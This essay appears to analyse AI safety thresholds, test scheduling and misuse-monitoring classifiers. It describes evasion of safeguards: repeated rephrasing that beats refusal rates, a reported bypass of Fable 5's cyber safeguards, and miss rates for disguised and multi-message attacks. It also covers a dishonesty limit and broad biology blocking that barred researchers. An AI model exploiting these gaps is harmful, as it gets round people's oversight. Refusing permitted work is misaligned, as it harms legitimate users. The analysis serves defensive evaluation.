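The tester therefore needs 59 queries with no answers. If the model answers one of them, the tester needs 93 queries in total to make the same claim, and after two answers, 124. Simply comparing the observed rate with the limit can mislead, because a tester who counts 4 answers to 100 queries could still be facing a true rate of about 9%. Stricter limits take many more queries. To show that a rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs nearly 3,000 queries with no answers.

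Even 3,000 queries would be cheap for an AI company. The harder problem is that the calculation applies only to queries like the ones in the test. It assumes that the tester drew them at random from everything attackers might send, but real attackers look for wording that works and can try repeatedly. If a model answers 4% of restricted queries, which is within xAI's limit, and each attempt is independent, someone who rephrases a request 50 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer.

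The count also gives every leaked answer the same weight, whether it repeats a textbook or supplies the step an attacker couldn't work out. A model that leaked only the most dangerous 2% of answers would pass, while one that leaked a harmless 6% would fail. A developer could partly correct for this by sorting queries by how much damage an answer would do and setting a far lower limit for the most dangerous ones.

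xAI's other number was weaker still. For the danger that people lose control of an AI system, the company set a limit on dishonesty of less than 1 in 2 on a test called MASK, which compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when a tester asks neutrally. A model could be dishonest in 49% of the cases and pass. It is also unclear how the rate on that test relates to a loss of control, since a single well-placed lie might do more harm than a hundred pointless ones. A limit of one half looks more like a figure that current models could meet than one that anybody derived from a harm.

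### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, while a risk threshold is based on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, often multiplied together. For example, a company might decide to accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills 10,000 people, which works out to one expected death a year.

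Anthropic's latest releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, share the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and organisations have to apply for it. Both fall on the same side of a capability threshold because they have the same abilities, but their risks could be quite different because their users and safeguards differ.

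The main argument for risk thresholds is that risk is what people ultimately care about. Established safety standards also define risk in terms of harm to people, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows one that treats it as the probability and severity of that harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a company that never states how much risk it will accept still accepts some through its choice of safeguards, which leaves outsiders with nothing definite to criticise. A stated limit would also let them see if the company later weakened its standards. None of the twelve developers scored as much as 25% for defining one.

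But nobody can calculate the risk well. For a biological attack, an estimate needs the number of people who would try, the share who would use the model, and how much more often they would succeed because of it. If each figure is uncertain by a factor of ten, the highest estimate is a thousand times the lowest. A company that wanted to release a model could get the answer it needed by picking reasonable-looking inputs. Multiplying probability by severity also hides a moral choice. A 1 in 100 million chance of killing 100 million people has the same expected toll as the example above, but a society might well decide to be stricter about the larger disaster.

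Capability is easier to test than risk, and a developer can test it before anyone has used the model for harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using both risk and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set its capability thresholds, and then base decisions about particular models mainly on those thresholds. This seems right for now, because a rough risk estimate can show that a capability threshold is ten times too lenient but can't show whether a company should release a particular model.

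Anthropic has kept its capability thresholds but now also assesses overall risk, without giving a number for how much is acceptable. Its policy requires a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. For the whole industry, it recommends that developers past a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Such an argument has an advantage over a bare test score because readers can disagree with it. But "strong" and "significantly" are no more precise than the words in the capability thresholds. Anthropic partly acknowledges this problem when it warns that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

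### The trouble with marginal risk

Some developers also measure marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds when other models, search engines and textbooks are already available. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

It makes sense to judge a model by what it adds to what is already available. If anyone can download a model that gives a certain piece of dangerous advice, a second company prevents little by refusing to give it. Tests that compare people using an AI model with people using only the internet rest on the same reasoning.

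If a developer compares its model with competitors' current models, the standard loosens whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous one. Suppose five companies in turn each release a model that raises the total danger by 10% from its previous level. Each can truthfully call its contribution small, but after the fifth release the danger is 61% higher. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warned that comparisons with competitors could collectively weaken standards in this way. Two companies could even each justify a release by citing the other's.

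The comparison is also hard to make accurately. A rival's model may contain the same knowledge but have better safeguards or far fewer users. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to compare its competitors' precautions with its own. And marginal risk is a poor guide to how much preparation the world needs, since hospitals and governments have to deal with the total risk.

Developers have put some limits on using marginal risk to justify going ahead. If Anthropic judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to proceed, it has to publish the comparison. If the argument plays a major role, the risk report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its safeguards after a competitor released a dangerous system without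 comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announced the change, judged that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remained more protective than the competitor. These conditions would slow a decline in standards but not stop it, because a company can keep weakening its safeguards as long as they stay slightly stronger than those of a rival that is also getting worse.

A fixed baseline avoids the problem. OpenAI's lower biology threshold measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher one gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a competitor's release in 2026 doesn't affect whether a model has crossed the threshold. An old baseline gets harder to test against over time, because the people in a trial's comparison group have grown used to newer tools, but this is a smaller problem than a drifting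 baseline.

### Whether the tests track the danger

The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). The trial split 153 people with little laboratory experience into a group that could use AI models and the internet and a group that had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, they attempted a series of tasks that together stood in for the laboratory work of producing a virus. The main outcome was how many people completed the core set of tasks.

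Very few did, 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, a difference that could easily be chance. People with AI did somewhat better in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, which just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hurt, to 2.62.

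The result suggests that a high score on written biology questions does not make a model a good laboratory coach. Models of that period did very well on such questions but had at most a modest effect on what novices could do in the laboratory. A developer that based its threshold only on such questions would probably have raised a false alarm in 2025, at least about the risk of models helping novices with laboratory work.

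The trial is weaker evidence that the models were safe. The percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial would more likely than not have missed a doubling of the completion rate. Working for about eight weeks in a supervised laboratory is also different from a long private effort by a determined person. The models date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the trial is now more useful for judging the tests than the current danger.

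*AI and biological risk* reports that an earlier trial of Meta's Llama 3 also found no significant benefit, either for people without training or for people with some training and practical experience. But those participants wrote plans for an attack and did not attempt the laboratory work that most novices in the later trial failed at. Neither study tested the kind of well-funded team described in Anthropic's higher threshold.

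### Anthropic's biology judgements in 2026

Anthropic judged twice in the autumn of 2026 that a new model had stayed below that higher threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) of September 1, it judged that the first of these, Claude Mythos 5.1, had crossed the lower threshold because it could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace rare experts. The publicly available version, Claude Fable 5.1, got the same biology safeguards as the model before it.

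In 2025, Anthropic treated doubt about whether a model had reached the lower threshold as enough reason to turn on stronger protections, but in September 2026 it did not treat doubt about the higher threshold the same way. The doubt may have been smaller the second time, or the company may have applied a looser standard. Outsiders can't tell which from the phrase "some uncertainty", and a rough probability would have been more informative.

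Based on the public evidence, outside reviewers agreed with the conclusion but thought it was weakly supported. Most of the support came from people grading the model's strategic judgement and ideas. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* noted that there may have been fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. This was still an improvement on Claude Opus 4, for which a single expert did the hands-on testing at the higher level.

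The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, a design task, had underestimated the model. Human participants had two or three hours for the task, while the model had about $50 worth of computing. Based on the salaries Anthropic pays for such work, the reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They suggested giving the model more computing power and publishing how its score changed, which would be a cheap way to check whether the score had levelled off. They were most concerned that Anthropic had reported no outside assessment of the biology results before release, although it had arranged one for the risks of models acting on their own.

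The second judgement concerned Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9. Teams of specialists had used the model on two projects, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths, which were presumably safe stand-ins for weapons work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. Graders thought it would take 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In 27 of 32 answers, participants across the two projects said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited only loosely relevant research and overestimated the originality of its ideas.

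One measure had risen by almost 80% and another was still low. Anthropic gave more weight to the second, which is reasonable because its threshold is about replacing an expert, and an attacker needs an expert whose plans work. But the company had not published in advance which measure would determine whether the model had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the threshold, and asked what higher number would have put it above.

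Mowshowitz also doubted that the tests would give warning of a sudden jump. Each model does a little better than the last, until one turns out to have made a large step or somebody finds a way around the models' usual failures. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," Mowshowitz wrote.

If a new model suddenly had good judgement, its feasibility scores would probably leap, and testers would see this before release, though perhaps after the company's own staff had begun using the model. The company could still keep the model from the public. But tests before release can't detect a method that somebody discovers afterwards. If a user found a way to make up for the model's poor judgement, for example by having a second model check its plans, a system that scored 3 in November might score 6 if tested again in January, even though the model itself hadn't changed.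 A threshold needs enough safety margin to cover that kind of improvement.

Developers could answer Mowshowitz's question about the missing number without going back to rigid thresholds. Before each round of tests, the company could write down which results it would treat as crossing the threshold, such as a feasibility score above 5 from two graders who don't work for it, and give this to an outside body. The company could still change the tests for the next model. But if it got one of those results and still decided that the model was below the threshold, it would have to explain why it had changed its mind.

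## Deciding how often to test

The safety margin a threshold needs depends partly on how long the operator waits between measurements. A longer wait means a danger can grow further before anyone sees it, so the threshold has to be lower.

### The lead-time rule

A short formula links the two. It has five terms besides the threshold, *T*:

- *D* is the level at which harm begins.
- *g* is the fastest rate at which the measured quantity can grow.
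- *gap* is the longest time between two tests.
- *R* is the time the response takes, from the test until the danger is under control.
- *e* is the most by which the instrument can read low.

Suppose that one test gives a reading just under the threshold, so nobody acts. The true level could already be as high as T + e. Before the next test it can grow by another g × gap. That test raises the alarm, but the level keeps rising during the response, by up to g × R. The total must stay below D, which means:

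T ≤ D − g × (gap + R) − e

Everything subtracted from D is the safety margin. An operator can reduce the margin it needs by testing more often, responding faster or buying a better instrument, but it usually has little control over g. If testers need weeks to get a result, those weeks count toward R, because the danger keeps growing while they wait. If the formula gives a threshold so low that healthy equipment would set it off, no threshold works with that gap between tests.

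### The rule on the line to East Palestine

The bearing that derailed the train at East Palestine rose from 103°F above the air temperature at Salem to 253°F at the next detector. That is 150°F in about 19 miles and 39 minutes, or 3.8°F a minute. The derailment followed within two minutes, so 253°F can serve as D. If the crew needed five minutes to hear an alarm and stop, and the detector made no error, the highest safe threshold was:

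253 − 3.8 × (39 + 5) ≈ 86°F

Norfolk Southern's 170°F threshold was about twice that. To keep it, the railroad would have needed detectors no more than 17 minutes apart, or about 8 miles at the train's average speed.

But the bearing was already on fire at Salem, so the reading there was too low. If a reading can be 50°F too low, the safe threshold drops to about 36°F. This bearing read 38°F at Sebring, before its temperature rose rapidly, and a railroad that stopped trains at such temperatures would stop many sound ones. With an error that large, the only practical remedy is to put the detectors closer together.

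A single extra detector might have been enough that night. If the bearing's temperature rose steadily with distance between the two readings, it passed 170°F about 8.5 miles after Salem. A detector there would have given the crew about 22 minutes of warning, based on when the train passed points along the route, or about 14 minutes if the train had run the remaining distance at 45 mph.

But assuming a straight line makes the system look better than it was, because the heating was speeding up. The reading rose by about 6°F a mile between Sebring and Salem and 7.8°F a mile after Salem. If the reading grew by a constant percentage per mile, the bearing reached 170°F about 10.5 miles after Salem, which leaves 18 minutes. The detector at 8.5 miles would then have measured about 154°F and raised no alarm.

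Some bearings fail much faster. The NTSB warns that a bearing can go from below the alarm temperature to seized in less than a minute. At its average speed, this train travels half a mile in that time. No railroad will build detectors that close together, so the fastest failures require a sensor on the car itself or better maintenance.

### Average gaps and largest gaps

After the East Palestine derailment, the six biggest US railroads promised to place detectors an average of 15 miles apart and to stop any train with a bearing above 170°F. Fortune (2024) noted that neither step seemed likely to have changed the outcome.

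An average spacing is the wrong thing to promise because it allows long gaps. The last two gaps between detectors before the derailment were 10.8 miles, from Sebring to Salem, and 19.2 miles, from Salem to East Palestine. They average 15 miles, so that stretch of track already met the new standard on the night of the accident.

The rule needs the largest gap because a danger can start anywhere, and it is more likely to start in a long gap than a short one. A bearing that began to fail at a random point between Sebring and East Palestine would have had a 64% chance of doing so in the longer gap.

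AI developers can make the same mistake. A company that runs twelve tests a year, six in the weeks before each of two releases, averages one test a month but could go nearly five months without testing.

### How often AI developers have said they will test

Early safety frameworks gave specific intervals, often in terms of effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's first framework, that December, set the interval at a twofold increase. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic lengthened its three-month interval to six months in October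 2024.

By December 2025, nine of the twelve published frameworks covered the timing of tests, according to METR. The exceptions were those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. The usual pattern was to test during training, before release and after it. Some current intervals apply to reports rather than tests, so a developer can report on time using old test results. Anthropic must now produce a risk report every three to six months. Under California's SB 53, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

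Using the rule to compare these intervals requires a value for g, and nobody has one for danger. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability, can stand in as an illustration. Epoch AI found that the index's top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, up from 6 points a year for earlier models that did not reason step by step.

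The index does not measure danger, since a model could score higher by improving at mathematics without becoming more useful to an attacker. It is also not a reliable guide to ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

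Converting effective compute into time takes one more assumption. The table borrows the ninefold yearly increase from Anthropic's example of normal progress.

| Test after every | Time between tests at the normal pace | Index points gained between tests | Points gained if progress doubles in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 3.5 | 7 |
| Twofold increase in effective compute | 3.8 months | 4.4 | 4.4 |
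| 6 months | 6 months | 7 | 14 |
| Fourfold increase | 7.6 months | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Sixfold increase | 9.8 months | 11.4 | 11.4 |

When progress speeds up, models can improve more between tests held at fixed calendar intervals. Intervals based on compute bring the next test sooner, but they lose this advantage when a model improves through better fine-tuning or tools, which add little compute. Anthropic originally used both kinds of interval and tested at whichever came first, so each made up for the other's weakness.

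### A threshold on the index

Suppose that harm begins at 180 on the index, an invented figure. The developer tests every six months and needs three months to put safeguards in place. For the error, Epoch AI's score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 161.1, with a plausible range up to 164.4, so a score can be about 3.4 points too low. The highest safe threshold is then:

180 − 14 × (0.5 + 0.25) − 3.4 ≈ 166

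The margin of 14 points is probably too small, even though it is larger than the whole rise in the top score between August 2025 and June 2026. It is based on an average rate of 14 points a year, but the rule requires the fastest plausible rate. In late 2024 the top score rose six points in about three months, a rate of 23 points a year.

Progress in the autumn of 2026 was faster still. Epoch AI's trend implied a score of about 168 by mid-November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026. The top score in June had been 162.5, so the frontier rose 11.5 points in five months, or about 28 points a year. Two scores are weak evidence for a rate, and this one may not last. But a developer that planned for it would have to lower the threshold in the example from 166 to about 156, a level that GPT-5.3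 Codex had already passed in February. Testing every three months instead of six would allow a threshold of about 163.

### A jump from one model to the next

The index moves fairly smoothly, but a particular dangerous ability may not. On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network that testers attack). GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never broke in. Two newer OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth.

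In April, the Institute had reported the first success by any model on a much easier range, a small and weakly defended company network. Zero Energy had stronger security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find their own.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Switching off safeguards is the right choice for a capability test, because it shows what the model can do if someone gets around them. The head start is more of a problem, because it made the test network easier to attack than its designers intended. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as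 78%.

Still, going from never succeeding to always succeeding between two generations is a large change, and it wasn't foreseeable from the earlier score. Part of the reason is that this kind of range scores each attempt only as a success or a failure. An attack may need dozens of steps, and one failure can end it. If an attack has 32 independent steps, the number in the Institute's easier range, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes 73%, and at 99.9%, 97%. A model can therefore improve steadily for months while its score stays close to zero.

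A test with many separate problems shows more of a model's progress than the full attack does. The security company Irregular gave the older and newer models 226 hacking challenges that use real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. That is also a steep rise, but a developer could have seen that the older model already solved some of the challenges. It makes sense to set the early alert on a graded test like this and use the full attack as confirmation.

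The jump also affects R. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience now. If the response includes hospitals and power companies strengthening their networks, R includes the time they need to do so, which is likely to be much longer than a developer needs to adjust its own safeguards.

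### Testing before release is late

Many of the dangers developers worry about can begin before the public gets a model. Thieves can steal it, and the company's own staff may have been using it for weeks. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches its "Critical" level, and a developer that tests only just before release would discover too late that a model had reached it. OpenAI issued its August 2026 warning about Astra while it was still preparing the model for release.

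How often a developer needs to test during training depends on how much the model changes between checkpoints, or saved versions. One checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the Institute's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference could be luck with so few attempts, but the newer checkpoint also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. A result for one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about the next, even when both have the same product name.

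A sensible schedule would tie testing to events that can raise the danger. The developer would run quick tests on checkpoints throughout training and a fuller set before staff start using the model. It would repeat the fuller set before release if the model has changed. After release, it would test again when someone finds a better way to use the model, and also at a fixed interval in case nobody has noticed such an improvement.

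### Continuous monitoring and the cost of frequent tests

Continuous monitoring brings the gap close to zero, but R and e remain. A sensor that checked a bearing every second would still give only a minute's warning of a failure that takes a minute to develop. For AI, continuous monitoring mostly means checking logs of what a model does, which are poor evidence of what it could do if someone asked. But if the logs show a model doing something its last test suggested it couldn't, the developer has good reason to test it again at once.

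More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer that tests twice a year has about a 10% chance of at least one that year. Monthly tests raise this to 46%. The developer can repeat a test before acting on an alarm, but the time this takes counts toward R.

Some tests cost far more to repeat than others. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on the Zero Energy range took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Most of the expense is in building the range, so once it exists, a developer could afford to repeat the test for every important checkpoint. Laboratory trials with novices are expensive each time they are run.

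The lead-time rule can help a developer choose between a rough test and a careful one. Suppose, again on the index, that a rough monthly test can be up to 6 points too low. A careful test is at most 2 points too low, but it is run every six months and takes two months to produce a result. If growth is 14 points a year and safeguards take three months to put in place, the rough test needs a margin of 10.7 points and the careful one 14.8. If growth doubles, the margins become 15.3 and 27.7. The rough test is better in both cases because it needs a smaller margin, and its advantage increases with the speed of progress. A developer could also use the rough test to decide when to start the careful one.

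This works only while the quick test can still distinguish between models. Once models pass nearly everything, as happened with Anthropic's quick biology tests, a high score puts no upper limit on a model's capability, and e could be any size. Zero Energy is now in much the same position. The Institute will need a harder range, or at least a graded score, to measure how much more capable the next model is than GPT-6.2 Astra.

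## Setting an alarm for misuse

A developer may test a model's capabilities only a few times a year, but its monitoring system has to check every conversation for misuse, often within seconds.

### From a message to a human reviewer

Monitoring starts with a low-compute check on all traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, the text goes to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model classifies the answer using the company's list of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk.

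For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that reads Astra's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. If the classifier predicts harmful content, the system pauses the answer while the safety reasoner checks it. A harmless user then waits briefly instead of being refused.

A threshold determines what a system does with a score, and a system can apply two thresholds to the same score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using requests about hacking sent to Google's Gemini model. A small classifier scores each request. The system lets low-scoring requests through, flags high-scoring ones, and sends only those in between to a full language model, which costs far more to run.

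A developer can block a model's response without refusing the user's request. When a classifier triggers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

The system also combines its findings across each account's requests, because a harmful project can consist of requests that look acceptable one at a time. When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review. The company can then monitor the user more closely, block more requests, suggest that the user apply for a vetted-access programme, or suspend the account. Bans are uncommon in everyday use. On ChatGPT, OpenAI typically gives a warning or blocks the answer.

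Human reviewers see only a small part of the traffic. Microsoft may bring them in to confirm or correct the software's decision when its automated review can't classify a complex case with enough confidence. Cases can also reach a person through reports, which anyone can make, and through users' appeals against penalties, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. The decision to tell the police has a separate threshold, which became publicly controversial after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

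### When acting is worth the cost

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is really dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the company acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

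p > F ÷ (F + M)

If acting against a harmless person is as bad as missing a dangerous one, the company should act when the probability of danger is above 50%. If missing a dangerous person is 99 times as bad, the company should act above 1%, even though 99 of every 100 people right at that threshold are harmless.

The rule gives each response its own threshold, because F depends on what the company does to a harmless person. Suppose a miss does 10,000 units of harm on an invented scale. Giving a harmless person a weaker model for one answer might do 1 unit of harm, so it is worthwhile when the probability of misuse is above 0.01%. Banning the person might do 500, so the threshold is 4.8%. A company can therefore sensibly block an answer on evidence far too weak for a ban.

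The formula doesn't supply values for F and M, and most of the people harmed by false alarms and misses are outside the company. When a classifier misses an attack, strangers suffer. A false alarm may lose the company a subscription, but it could set a medical researcher back by weeks. A company that counts only its own losses will set a different threshold from one that counts everyone's.

Anthropic was open about this tradeoff when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. It blocked almost all biology questions at launch because misuse could be catastrophic and refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%, though Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers still couldn't use Fable 5 for their work. Blocking broadly was defensible given the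 stakes, but biologists bore most of the burden, while Anthropic and its other customers got the model sooner.

A government can also make a miss worse for the company. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it because Amazon researchers had found a way past its cyber safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the miss itself had probably done little harm. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding work. After an experience like that, a company has reason to set its threshold lower than the danger to the public alone would justify.

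Kramár and colleagues published the weights they used to set thresholds and compare classifiers. They gave a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests, 5 to the miss rate, and 2 to the false-alarm rate on harmless security requests. These weights apply to rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. If one request in a million is an attack, each missed attack counts about 100,000 times as much as each false alarm on an ordinary request, even though the miss rate has only a tenth of the weight.

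With a weight of 2, a false alarm counts the same for a security worker as for anyone else if security workers' requests are 25 times rarer than ordinary ones. If their requests are more common than that, it counts for less.

### A billion users and a thousand dangerous ones

The cost rule requires a probability, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the AI company Reflection AI trained by giving harmful and harmless text equal weight. Even if such a classifier is perfectly calibrated for that weighting, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the text is harmful only where half of all text is harmful. If one piece in a million is harmful, the same score means a chance of about 1 in 111,000.

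An invented example shows how this affects an alarm system. A service has a billion users, of whom 1,000, or one in a million, are dangerous. A detector catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 900 true flags and about a million false ones, so only one flagged user in about 1,100 is dangerous. By the cost rule, acting against every flagged user makes sense only if a miss is at least 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be true if the action is a brief pause in an answer, but it is unlikely to be true if the action is a ban.

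In this example, a slower but more accurate classifier then checks only the flagged users. It recognises 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless ones. Human reviewers examine the users it keeps, catching 95% of the dangerous ones and misjudging 2% of the harmless ones.

| After this stage | Dangerous users still flagged | Harmless users still flagged | Share who are dangerous |
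|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Second classifier | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| Human review | 770 | 200 | 79% |

The second classifier makes human review practical. If a reviewer can handle 36 cases a day, 15 reviewers could check its output in 20 working days, or about a month. Without it, the company would need about 1,400 reviewers. But adding the classifier also means more misses, because each stage loses some of the dangerous users that the previous stage caught. The first classifier misses 100 dangerous users, and the full system misses 230.

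The example also assumes that the second classifier's error rates hold for users the first has flagged. But harmless users who trigger the first classifier are often those whose work looks most like an attack, so they may trigger the second too. Using two classifiers that work differently helps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that when one classifier read a model's activations and the other read the text, their mistakes were more independent than when both read the text. The mixed pair also stopped more attacks.

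Adding up flags across an account can quickly raise the probability that its user is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous user is 20 times as likely as a harmless one to trigger a flag in any given week. If the initial probability is one in a million, a flag in one week raises it to 1 in 50,000, flags in two weeks to 1 in 2,500, and flags in four weeks to about 1 in 7. But this works only if each flag is independent evidence. A toxicology student may trigger the same classifier every week for the same innocent reason, in which case the tenth flag adds almost nothing to the first.

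### Published error rates

Anthropic has released the clearest figures from live traffic. According to its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its first classifiers against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic then tested a two-stage replacement on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025. The test was a shadow deployment, which recorded what the system would have done without blocking anything. The first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, which would have refused 0.05% of all queries.

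The table compares these figures with tests of other systems that companies have deployed or built for deployment.

| System | Tested on | False alarms | Misses | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version | Customer traffic | 0.38% | Not measured on traffic | 23.7% more computing |
| Cunningham and colleagues, two stages | A month of customer traffic | 0.05% | Not measured on traffic | About 1% more computing |
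| Kramár and colleagues, activation classifier for hacking | Collected prompts | 0.7% of ordinary requests, 6.7% of harmless security requests | 8.6% of short attacks | Less than 1/10,000 of a language-model classifier's |
| Alfano and colleagues, activation classifier for hacking | Recorded AI agent sessions | Set to at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions | 6.9% of harmful passages | 0.6% less output, plus one extra processor |
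| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's biology safeguards | An outside firm's question set | 4.7% | 17.1% | Not published |

These rows can't be used to rank the systems, because each developer tested on different material. Reflection AI's classifier, for example, had a 5% false-alarm rate, which would be intolerable on everyday traffic, but the harmless sessions in its test were deliberately hard to classify.

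Anthropic's false-alarm figures are actually refusal rates, since nobody checked every refused query, but dangerous users are so rare that nearly all of those refusals are probably false alarms. The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a version of the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. An intermediate design refused 0.036% but cost about eight times as much to run as the final one, so Anthropic accepted somewhat more refusals in return for a much lower cost.

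An average can also hide who gets refused. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam set but 26% of those in a much harder, specialist set. Heavy users are also more likely to be refused at least once. At a rate of 0.05% per query, someone who sends 1,000 queries a month has a 39% chance of at least one refusal that month, if refusals occur at random. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but a rate per session can't be compared directly with a rate per query.

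Misses are much harder to measure. In the invented example, the first classifier overlooks 100 dangerous people among 999 million unflagged users, so a company that checked unflagged users at random would have to examine about 10 million to find one. Miss rates therefore come from test sets, and they depend heavily on which attacks the testers include. One classifier that Kramár and colleagues tried missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks in a format absent from its training data. The classifier in the table, which they chose for further work, missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of attacks that testers had disguised.

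The test of Reflection AI's classifier leaves out many of the borderline cases, where a classifier is most likely to go wrong. A language model labelled the test passages, and the score excludes those it couldn't label consistently.

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Astra's safeguards had a lower miss rate than those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol (17.1%, down from 33.8%), but a higher false alarm rate (4.7%, up from 1%). If one biology request in 10,000 were harmful, that change would be worthwhile only if a miss did more than about 2,200 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is plausible when the miss gives someone help with a biological weapon.

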